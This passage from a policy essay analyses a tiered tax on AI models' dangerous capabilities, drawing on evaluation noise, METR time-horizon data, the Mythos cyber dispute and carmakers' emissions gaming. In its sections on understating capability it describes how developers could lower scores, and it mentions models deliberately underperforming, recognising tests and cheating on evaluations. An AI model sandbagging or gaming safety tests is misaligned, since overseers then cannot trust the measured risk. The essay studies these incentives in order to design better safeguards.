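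Manufacturers also cut sugar just far enough to avoid the tax. Scarborough and colleagues found a cluster of drinks with between 4.5 and 5 g of sugar after the levy began. Purchases fell most in the lower tier, which is closest to the tax-free threshold. *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households* found that a year after the levy began, households were buying 85.8% less of the drinks in that tier than expected, by volume, and 37.8% less of those in the upper tier.

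The levy's thresholds and rates help explain this. The median drink in the lower tier had 7 g of sugar, so its maker could save 18p a litre by removing just over 2 g. The median drink in the upper tier had 10.6 g, so its maker had to remove nearly 6 g to save 24p a litre. Removing just enough to reach the lower tier saved only 6p.

So notches can work well even though they are crude. Scarborough and colleagues estimate that the levy cut the average sugar content of these drinks by 2.13 g per 100 ml, or 38%. It also raised less money than expected, because so many drinks had already escaped the tax. The UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025) puts first-year receipts at £240 million, against a forecast of £520 million. That is a success for a corrective tax, but a government that planned to spend the money on AI safety should expect a similar shortfall.

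The analogy is limited because a developer may be able to lower an AI model's score without making the model less dangerous. A drink with 4.9 g of sugar contains less sugar than one with 7 g, but a model that scores 69 is not necessarily less dangerous than one that scores 80.

### Tiers defined by harm

The law could define tiers by how much harm a model might do instead of by test scores. In October 2026, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the bill reflects its own policy framework, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The draft contains no tax, but it sets a threshold based on potential harm. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable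 and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

California already uses the same thresholds in its AI safety law, SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could cross either one. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people instead of 50, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that causing $999 million of damage and killing 49 people apparently isn't a problem. Any threshold can be mocked this way, but under a levy the difference between 49 deaths and 51 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a developer.

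More seriously, these thresholds specify how bad an incident could be but describe its probability only with words such as "foreseeable". A corrective tax must account for both. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of causing $900 million. The expected harm is $2 million a year from the first and $90 million from the second, yet only the first could cross the $1 billion threshold. A single threshold also puts a model that might help kill 60 people in the same tier as one that might help kill 60 million. The tax would need several thresholds, each with a probability.

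Harm-based tiers put biology and hacking on one scale, which test scores do not, and they don't have to be redefined when models get better at tests. But assessors can't observe a model's future harm, so someone still has to decide which test results indicate which tier. It may be most workable for the law to define the tiers by expected harm and for an agency to publish the matching scores.

### When the charge falls, and what happens after the test

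The simplest option is to tax a model once, when its developer releases it. But the developer then owes as much for a model used for three months as for one used for three years, and has a reason to keep selling old models. A yearly tax follows use more closely and ends when the developer retires the model. It suits downloadable models less well because their developers can't recall them, so a single payment at release to cover the expected years of use would make more sense for those.

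A model should be re-tested after a major upgrade, and its tax bill should change only if its score or tier has changed. Charging for every upgrade would discourage developers from fixing safety problems.

The government must also decide whether to charge for models that a company uses only internally. If it doesn't, a developer could avoid the levy by keeping its most capable model for its own research, where the model might still escape or be stolen. SB 53 gives some precedent for including these models. According to a California Assembly analysis, its definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Developers produce too many intermediate versions during training to test them all, so the levy could apply once a model had been in regular internal use for, say, 30 days.

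A model can also become more dangerous after its test. Suppose a small company fine-tunes Birch's model on examples of hacking and raises its hacking score from 69 to 75. If the company has to pay the difference, it owes another $180 million a year under the tiers, or $24 million under the smooth charge on the worst score. Charges this large would probably end most fine-tuning of models near a boundary. Alternatively, the assessor could fine-tune the model during the original test and charge Birch for what it finds. Birch would then pay for a danger that only a few customers create, but it is also best placed to prevent it. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that California's SB 53 counts the operations used in fine-tuning and later modifications towards its compute threshold.

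Another developer might train a new model on the outputs of Cedar's model, a process called distillation. A capability levy could handle this fairly easily by testing the copy like any other model. Nobody would have to prove where its abilities came from, and a low training cost would not reduce the bill. But the copy could go untaxed if the levy applied only to large developers. Anthropic's framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. A small company with a cheap, dangerous copy would fall below all of these thresholds. A levy that used them would need an exception to cover copies of top-tier models.

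The hardest case is a model that stays the same while the tools around it improve. A year after the test, someone may write better software for running it as an agent or connect it to laboratory equipment. The Frontier Model Forum thinks a new ability to help with laboratory work could warrant a thorough assessment even if the model is below the frontier on general benchmarks. Yearly re-tests with the best tools then available would catch most such changes, but only after a delay. The developer should probably also have to report any new tool it builds that might move the model up a tier.

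### Keeping the scale up to date

The boundaries in the invented schedule would soon become outdated. Suppose every developer's worst score rose by 12 points a year. After three years Alder would be at 71, and all three developers would be in tier 3, paying the same. Birch and Cedar would have reached the maximum of 100, so the test could no longer measure any difference between them.

Part of this is appropriate. If Alder's model has become as dangerous as Cedar's once was, Alder should pay what Cedar paid. The government therefore shouldn't raise the boundary just because models have improved. But it needs harder tests, and it has to find the score on them that matches the old boundary.

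Giving the same models both the old test and the new one can show where a tier boundary falls on the new test. Suppose two reference models scored 60 and 80 on the old test and score 30 and 50 on the new one. A score of 70 on the old test then corresponds to about 40 on the new one, so the boundary for tier 3, the top tier, moves from 70 to 40 while the ability needed to reach it stays the same. This method requires developers to keep some retired models available, and it works only if the two tests measure much the same skill.

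A government could instead define the top tier relative to the frontier, for example as all models within ten points of the highest score. That scale would never go out of date, but Cedar could drop to a lower tier because a competitor had released a more dangerous model, even though Cedar's own model did as much harm as before.

The harm from a given score can change too. If software companies fix most of the flaws that a model with a hacking score of 70 can find, that model becomes less dangerous, and its tax rate should fall. If cheap laboratory robots spread, a model with a given biology score might become more dangerous. The rates or tier boundaries would then need to change, even if the test stays the same.

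The UK government has been slow to adjust the soft drinks levy. It will lower the tax-free limit for the first time in January 2028, almost ten years after the levy began, and will start taxing sweetened milk drinks at the same time. It had proposed a limit of 4 g of sugar from April 2027, but settled on 4.5 g after manufacturers complained that it was "moving the goalposts". It has also promised no further changes during this Parliament. Drinks with between 4.5 and 4.9 g of sugar make up about 11% of soft drink sales. This cluster will presumably move to just below the new limit, and the government's own example of a likely response is a drink that goes from 4.9 g to 4.4 g.

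The manufacturers had a point when they said that changing a recipe takes about two years. AI developers also need notice, but two years is too long for an AI levy because the tests and the models may both be obsolete by then. Scarborough and colleagues suggested lowering the sugar limit gradually, as the UK had done with its salt targets. The agency running a capability levy could do something similar by publishing its method in advance and resetting the boundaries every six months. Developers would then know how the agency would calculate the boundaries, though not the exact numbers.

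This works only if the agency can make changes. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects to Anthropic's draft partly because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and only Congress could strengthen the rules. A levy with its test scores written into the statute would have the same weakness, and developers near the top of a tier would have a financial reason to lobby against every update.

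## How measurement error changes the bill

Under the invented three-tier schedule, Cedar paid $180 million more than Birch because its model scored 71 and Birch's scored 69. A real test of ordinary size could not reliably separate the two models. On a 100-task test, they would differ by two tasks, and either model could gain or lose that many by luck. Low reliability reduces the welfare gain from a levy, as the R-squared calculation showed, but a developer will care more about the effect on its own bill.

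### What luck costs near a boundary

Suppose a developer owes an extra $200 million a year if its model succeeds on at least half of 100 dangerous tasks. Let c be the model's true ability, meaning its success rate over an unlimited supply of such tasks, and let c* be the boundary of 50%. The standard error, σ, is the typical distance between the measured score and c. For 100 independent tasks and a success rate near 50%, it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The expected tax is then approximately

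$200 million × Φ((c − c*)/σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given number of standard errors. A model with a true ability of 45% is one standard error below the boundary. Φ(−1) is about 0.16, so its developer has a 16% chance of paying and an expected tax of $32 million.

| True ability | Expected tax, 25 tasks | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
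|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $32 million | $5 million | almost $0 |
| 45% | $62 million | $32 million | $5 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 55% | $138 million | $168 million | $195 million |
| 60% | $168 million | $195 million | $200 million |

For a risk-neutral developer, which cares only about its average cost, measurement error replaces the notch with a gradual rise in expected tax. This can improve behaviour. In the earlier example, where each point was worth $10 million a year in profit and the tax rose by $180 million at a score of 70, no developer would choose a score between 70 and 88. With a standard error of 5 points, the range developers would avoid shrinks to about 66 to 80. With a standard error above about 7 points, no developer would weaken its model at all, which is the better outcome if each point does only $4 million of harm.

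But because of noise, developers with equally capable models can also owe different amounts. If two developers each have a model with a true ability of 45%, there is a 27% chance that exactly one of them will pay the $200 million. A company that releases many models can expect these errors to average out, but a start-up with only one model might stay far below the boundary for fear of bankruptcy.

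Taxing a model on its highest score adds an upward bias. Suppose a model has a true ability of 45% in each of biology, hacking and loss of control, and the errors in the three tests are independent. The chance that at least one score reaches 50% is 40%, so the expected tax is $81 million, compared with $32 million if the tax used only one test.

The formula assumes that errors average out to zero. If a test makes every model look 10 points weaker than it is, a model with a true ability of 55% will score 45% on average, and its expected tax will fall from $168 million to $32 million. Using 400 tasks would lower the expected tax further, to $5 million, because scores would cluster more closely around 45%.

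### Too few tasks

The best-documented example of noise in AI testing is METR's time horizon, a measure of how hard a software task a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR tries the model on many tasks and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

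Here t is how long the task takes a skilled person, β is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If a levy charged $20 million for each doubling of the time horizon, the bills at the two ends of that interval would differ by about $73 million. METR's Joel Becker told Lee (2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*) that adding or removing a single task might have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

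METR (2026) considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its time horizon estimates, often a factor of two in each direction. Only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours. Decisions about the analysis also affect the estimates. Dropping the roughly 15% of tasks that METR has published would have cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR thinks the higher scores on those tasks were legitimate, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them. But if a tax tier had begun at eight hours, counting the public tasks would have moved Opus 4.6 into it.

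The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by skilled people fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The confidence intervals on time horizons became 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Comparisons between models therefore seem more reliable than any one model's time horizon. A levy could set its threshold at the performance of a particular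 older model instead of at eight hours, so that errors common to all models would largely cancel out.

Doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal gains in ability, either. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks get barely harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, but a charge per doubling would tax both tenfold increases equally.

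### Run-to-run variation

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Repeating the attempts removes less of the error than one might expect, because many tasks give the same result every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

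Suppose a test of 100 tasks has the same pattern, and the model has a 50% chance of passing each mixed task on any run. With one run per task, the standard error is 5 points. Most of that error comes from which tasks the assessor happens to choose, so adding runs reduces it only a little, to 4.2 points with six runs per task (the number METR uses) and 4.1 points with unlimited runs. Doubling the number of tasks, with one run each, would reduce it to 3.5 points.

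### Elicitation and scoring rules

Testers' effort can change a score by more than luck does. METR first uses a small development set of tasks to choose the software that lets the model use tools and to fix spurious failures. It then runs the model on a separate, larger set. Two competent teams could make different choices at the first stage and get different scores for the same model.

The tax also depends on how many attempts the test allows. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Many count a single attempt, while others count a success if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts works. A model with a 20% chance of success on every attempt at every task would score 20% with one attempt, 83% with 8 and 97% with 16. The right rule depends on the danger, because a hacker can often retry easily, whereas someone working with a pathogen may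 have few chances.

Graders' judgement is also a source of error. METR uses software and people to flag runs where a model may have cheated, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. In the ExploitGym benchmark, a model must use a known software flaw to run its own code, and an AI judge decides whether it used the right flaw. The benchmark has 898 flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60–70% of them can be used to run code, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. A model that succeeded on half of the flaws would score 50 without this adjustment and 77 with it, enough to put it in a different tier of the invented schedule.

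### Tests that are too easy

A test is saturated when leading models score near its maximum. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Lee reports that the leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, close enough for the differences to be noise.

METR's time horizons behave differently because they have no maximum. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, few tasks remain to show where its ability ends, and the upper end of the confidence interval rises sharply. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Its November update added tasks that should take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

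Scoring harder tasks can again depend on human judgement. Newsroom America reports that the update also included open-ended work with no automatic way to check the answer. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. That result was clear, but if a tax tier depended on how useful an expert found a model's work, the developer would have good reason to ask for a different expert.

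### Tests of the wrong thing

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers laboratory methods and fixing failed experiments. It excludes explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts human experts' score at 21.1% on the questions that need no images. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices scored 5.1% with ordinary internet access and 27.7% when they also had AI models. The experts and novices may not have answered exactly the same questions, but AI appears to have brought novices to about expert level or above.

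In the laboratory, AI helped much less. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers off.

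Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

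A tax of $10 million for each percentage point that AI adds to novices' success rate would be $226 million based on the virology test and nothing based on the laboratory trial.

The gap may have several causes. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills are also hard to convey in text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants may also not have gotten the most out of the models, since 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image.

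The laboratory trial comes closer to measuring the danger a levy should charge for, but it would be a poor basis for a tax bill. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that a rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. At $10 million a point, the tax could be anywhere from zero to $60 million. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 1,100 people in each group. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the frontier, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as an estimate of the worst case. A trained biologist might have got much more from the same models.

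The same gap exists outside biology. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that top its general capability index.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found some support for both views.

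Epoch combined the benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some of the confusion arose because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which hid the stronger version's lead.

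It was much less clear how far Mythos Preview had advanced at finding flaws. Epoch knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for this. Recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for such work, so the organisations might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on older models. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

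A levy would have required choosing between these readings. A tax on exploit writing would probably have been much higher for Mythos Preview than for GPT-5.5, while a tax on finding flaws might have been about the same for both. An attacker needs both abilities, and a model that supplies the scarcer one presumably adds more danger, but the scores don't show which is scarcer.

Tests by different teams did not settle how dangerous Claude Mythos Preview was in practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Quinn, a reporter, noted that the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. Mozilla, which used the model on its own software, thought it was as good as elite security researchers. These teams gave the model different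 tasks under different conditions, so their disagreements do not show how much scores would vary on the same test.

### Why a test cannot show that an ability is absent

A model that breaks into a test network, if nobody finds that it cheated, can break into similar networks, but one that fails might still have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or more attempts. The institute reported that Mythos Preview completed a difficult simulated attack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model it had tested had failed all ten. Ten failures are consistent with a real success rate of up to about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 failures the limit is about 3%, which is still high enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times.

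Those limits account only for chance. They assume that the testers' methods were as good as an attacker's would be and that the model performed as well as it could. Recent models often identify a prompt as a possible test, which makes a failure harder to interpret.

Testers can give stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability by looking at more than its scores. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to check the model's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose, and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results might be misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident in the capabilities it had measured. The same monitoring found many cases of the model cheating, so testers need to check successes too.

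For a levy, a low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, and repeating the same weak test will not make that evidence much stronger.

### Which remedies work

The simplest way to reduce noise is to add tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This considerably narrowed the confidence intervals for recent models. But the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of tasks. A test would need about 540 tasks to cut from 16% to 1% the chance that a model with a true ability of 45% crosses the 50% boundary.

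Recruiting enough skilled people to time on long tasks would be harder than paying them. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Timing four people on each of 100 such tasks would cost at least $3.2 million, which is small compared with a $200 million tax, but it would require 400 skilled people who could each spare a month.

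An assessor could save effort by giving every model 100 tasks and adding several hundred more only for models that score near a boundary. How the assessor uses the extra results makes a large difference, as these examples for the $200 million step show. Each test has 100 new tasks unless the table lists a different number.

| Rule | Chance of paying at a true ability of 45% | 50% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
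| One test | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| One test with 400 tasks | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| Two tests, averaged | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Two tests, lower score counts | 3% | 25% | 71% |
| One test, tax due only from 58% | 0.5% | 5% | 27% |

Averaging repeated test scores helps the developer if the model's true ability is below the tax boundary and the government if it is above. Letting a developer retake the test and keep the lower score mostly helps developers. If the lowest of four scores counted, the developer of a model with a true ability of 55% would pay the tax only half the time. A retest should therefore use new tasks and count as much as the first test.

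Averaging works less well when teams differ in how well they elicit a model's abilities. If one team gets a model to succeed on 60% of the tasks and another gets 40%, the first team has probably found a better method, and an attacker might find it too. But taking the highest score would overstate ability, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. With five equally good teams and a standard error of 5 points, it would be about 6 points too high on average. The assessor could instead run the best team's method on tasks that no team has seen, which is the purpose of METR's separate development set.

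The last row of the table shows a tolerance band, under which the higher tax applies only if a score clears the boundary by a margin, here 8 points. The band protects developers from an unlucky result, but once they know about it, the boundary is effectively 58%. If weak elicitation already makes scores too low, the band also makes undertaxing more likely. A gradual increase would help more. If the tax rose by $10 million a point between 40% and 60%, the typical error in the bill for a model at exactly 50% would be about $48 million, compared with $100 million under a single step.

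Adding questions doesn't help when a test measures the wrong thing. Ten thousand virology questions would not show how well a novice can keep cells alive with the model's help. An agency could run a laboratory trial every year or two and use the result to set the tax per point on the cheaper test, but that rate would still be based on models at least a year old.

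## The incentive to understate what a model can do

AI developers have good commercial reasons to show off what their models can do. High benchmark scores attract customers, and a model that is very good at attacking software is usually good at writing it too. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, sceptics thought the company was exaggerating its abilities. Under a capability levy, people would start to wonder whether developers were understating their models' abilities instead. In the invented three-tier schedule, a hacking score of 69 instead of 71 would save a developer $180 million a year.

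Developers would still want to advertise the skills that customers pay for, which would limit how far they could understate them. An assessor could predict each model's hacking score from the results its developer advertises, and look more closely at any model that scored well below the prediction.

### Ways to get a lower score

A developer can lower its score without falsifying anything, most easily through weak elicitation. If it runs the tests itself, it can assign them to a junior team, allow two weeks instead of two months and use off-the-shelf tools. An agency would struggle to prove that this was deliberate, because nobody has agreed how much effort is enough. In the earlier example with a $200 million step, scoring 10 points too low saved the developer $136 million in expected tax.

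A developer can also submit an early version of its model. Models keep changing until release, so a version from six weeks before launch may be clearly weaker than the one customers get. This happens even with no tax at stake. Some testers, for example, used an early version of Mythos Preview and found it close to GPT-5.5.

If the developer knows roughly which tasks the assessor uses, it can design the model to do badly on those tasks but keep the wider ability.

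The developer can also run the test several times in private and file the lowest score. Suppose again that a test has 100 tasks, a standard error of 5 points and a boundary at 50%. A model with a true ability of 55% scores above the boundary about 84% of the time. If the developer may file the lowest of three independent runs, the filed score is above the boundary only if all three scores are, which happens about 60% of the time (0.84³).

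| Runs to choose from | Chance of paying at a true ability of 55% | Chance of paying at 60% | Expected tax at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 98% | $168 million |
| 3 | 60% | 93% | $119 million |
| 5 | 42% | 89% | $84 million |
| 10 | 18% | 79% | $36 million |

These figures assume new tasks for every run. Scores vary less if all the runs use the same 100 tasks, since a model always passes some tasks and always fails others. With the task mix from the earlier example of run-to-run variation, the developer of a model at 55% would still pay about 71% of the time after three runs. Choosing among runs also helps the developer little if the model is far above the boundary. At a true ability of 65%, the developer would pay 99% of the time even with ten runs to choose from.

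An assessor could prevent this kind of selection by running the official test once, on its own computers. Weak elicitation is harder to prevent because the developer usually knows better than anyone else how to get good work out of its model.

### How large a fine would have to be

Suppose an honest developer would owe a tax of T, while one that cheats owes nothing unless the agency catches it, which happens with probability p. A developer that the agency catches pays the tax and a fine, F. Cheating then costs p(T + F) on average, and honesty costs T. Cheating stops being worthwhile when p(T + F) is at least T, which means that

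F ≥ T(1 − p)/p

If the agency catches one cheat in five, p is 0.2 and the fine must be at least four times the tax. For a tax of $200 million, that is $800 million on top of the tax. If it catches one in twenty, the minimum fine is $3.8 billion. Unless the agency catches everyone, collecting the unpaid tax without a fine doesn't deter a developer that cares only about its average cost, because the average payment from cheating, pT, is less than the tax, T.

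The same formula works for cheating that only makes a lower tax more likely, with the expected saving in place of T. Choosing the lowest of three runs saves the developer in the example about $49 million, so the fine would have to be about $200 million if p is 0.2.

Fines this large create two problems. One is that a developer can't pay more than it has. A start-up with $300 million in assets can lose at most $300 million, so a $3.8 billion fine deters it no more than a $300 million fine would.

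The other problem is proving that a developer understated its model's capability. Suppose a model scores 47 on its official test and 55 when the agency tests it again. Two 100-task tests of the same model, both run honestly, will differ by at least 8 points in that direction about 13% of the time. To accuse fewer than 1% of honest developers, the agency would have to ignore any gap below about 17 points. But a developer that reports the lowest of three runs lowers its score by only about 4 points on average, so that rule would rarely catch it. The law would have to punish particular conduct, such as hiding a test run or knowingly submitting a weaker version, and the agency would need evidence of that conduct.

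### What European carmakers did

The closest evidence on how companies behave when a test result affects their taxes comes from cars. Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on a car's laboratory fuel consumption rating. After that, EU emissions standards and national car taxes began to reward low ratings. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the ratings with the fuel that cars used on the road. According to a research brief on the study, *Who benefits when firms game corrective policies*, the average gap for 2014 models was more than 50%, so a car with that gap and a rating of 5 litres per 100 kilometres would have used over 7.5. The growth in the gap implied that about 65% of the improvement in rated fuel economy since the policies began did not occur on the road.

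Most of the gap between test and on-road results did not require fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, found a gap of 40% for private cars and 45% for company cars in 2016, up from roughly 10% in the early 2000s. In CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2016), the group's European director, Peter Mock, attributed about three-quarters of the gap to carmakers exploiting loopholes in the test rules. For example, they tested cars with specially prepared tyres and fully charged batteries. Weak elicitation is similar because the tester follows the written procedure but gets an unrepresentative result.

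Volkswagen went further by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. US regulators accused the company in 2015, after independent researchers had measured the cars' emissions on the road. CleanTechnica (2016) noted that most manufacturers had apparently not used anything so blatant, but that official fuel figures still very rarely matched real ones. A fine would have addressed Volkswagen's conduct but done little about the tyres.

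Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *Gap between reported and actual fuel economy higher than ever before* points out that the gap cost governments money because they based vehicle taxes on the laboratory values. Car buyers seem to have benefited overall. Gaming a test costs less than building a more efficient car, and carmakers pass some of the saving on in lower prices. In most of Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, the lower prices outweighed what buyers lost by relying on false ratings. The people who lost were those harmed by the extra carbon emissions, valued at about $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014. AI customers would probably be in the same position as car buyers. If a developer understated its model's dangers and paid less tax, its customers might get a cheaper model and would have little reason to complain.

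Europe introduced a better test in 2017, which helped for a while. newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2024) reports that it cut the gap between official and on-road values from 33% to 8% in 2018. Over the next four years, official fuel consumption and emission values fell by 7.3% but on-road values by only 2.3%, which implies a gap of about 14% by 2022. Government of the Netherlands' *Real world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars* (2025) found that the gap for petrol and diesel cars had been growing again since 2022. The new test was still much better than the old one, but carmakers undid part of the improvement within a few years. AI developers might do so sooner, because they release new models far more often than carmakers do.

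AI is also harder to check than cars. Fuel-card records show how much fuel a car actually uses, but there is no comparable record of how much a model helps attackers, so a 50% gap between tested and real danger could go unnoticed for years.

### Anthropic's August risk report

A company can also understate a result through its choice of words. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI makes its models improve twice as fast as they otherwise would. In an August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

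METR read the private version, which expressed less certainty than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the acceleration was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

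METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

This finding doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. "Less than a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a wider study published the same day, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That explains why outsiders can't check METR's conclusions, but not the wording of the August report, which was a separate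 decision. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it, so an honest difference in judgement is possible.

No tax depended on the answer, but if a levy had charged $200 million at a factor of 2, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to prefer "less than two", and it would not have needed to hide anything. In METR's main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark results through October, the pace had risen by a factor of about 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Changing only the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed moved the estimate to anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR judged that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. A developer could therefore file 1.1 with accurate data and a respectable method. To prevent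 that, the agency would have to choose the method before anyone saw the results.

Opinion had changed by November. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's wider assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view and had not seen the unredacted version. Four days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

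### When developers sincerely disagree about the risk

A developer may also report a low risk because it believes the risk is low. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study what a corrective tax can achieve in that case. In their model, a developer first decides how many people may use a new algorithm and later whether to release it to everyone. Each user harms other people by an unknown amount. A limited first release may reveal that amount, and a larger one is more likely to do so. Developers are more optimistic than the regulator, and the regulator cannot observe by how much.

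One option is to tax the harm after it happens. This works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. But suppose a release is worth $100 million, and the regulator expects it to do $150 million of harm but the developer expects only $50 million. The developer expects a tax bill of $50 million, so it goes ahead with a release that the regulator thinks will do more harm than good.

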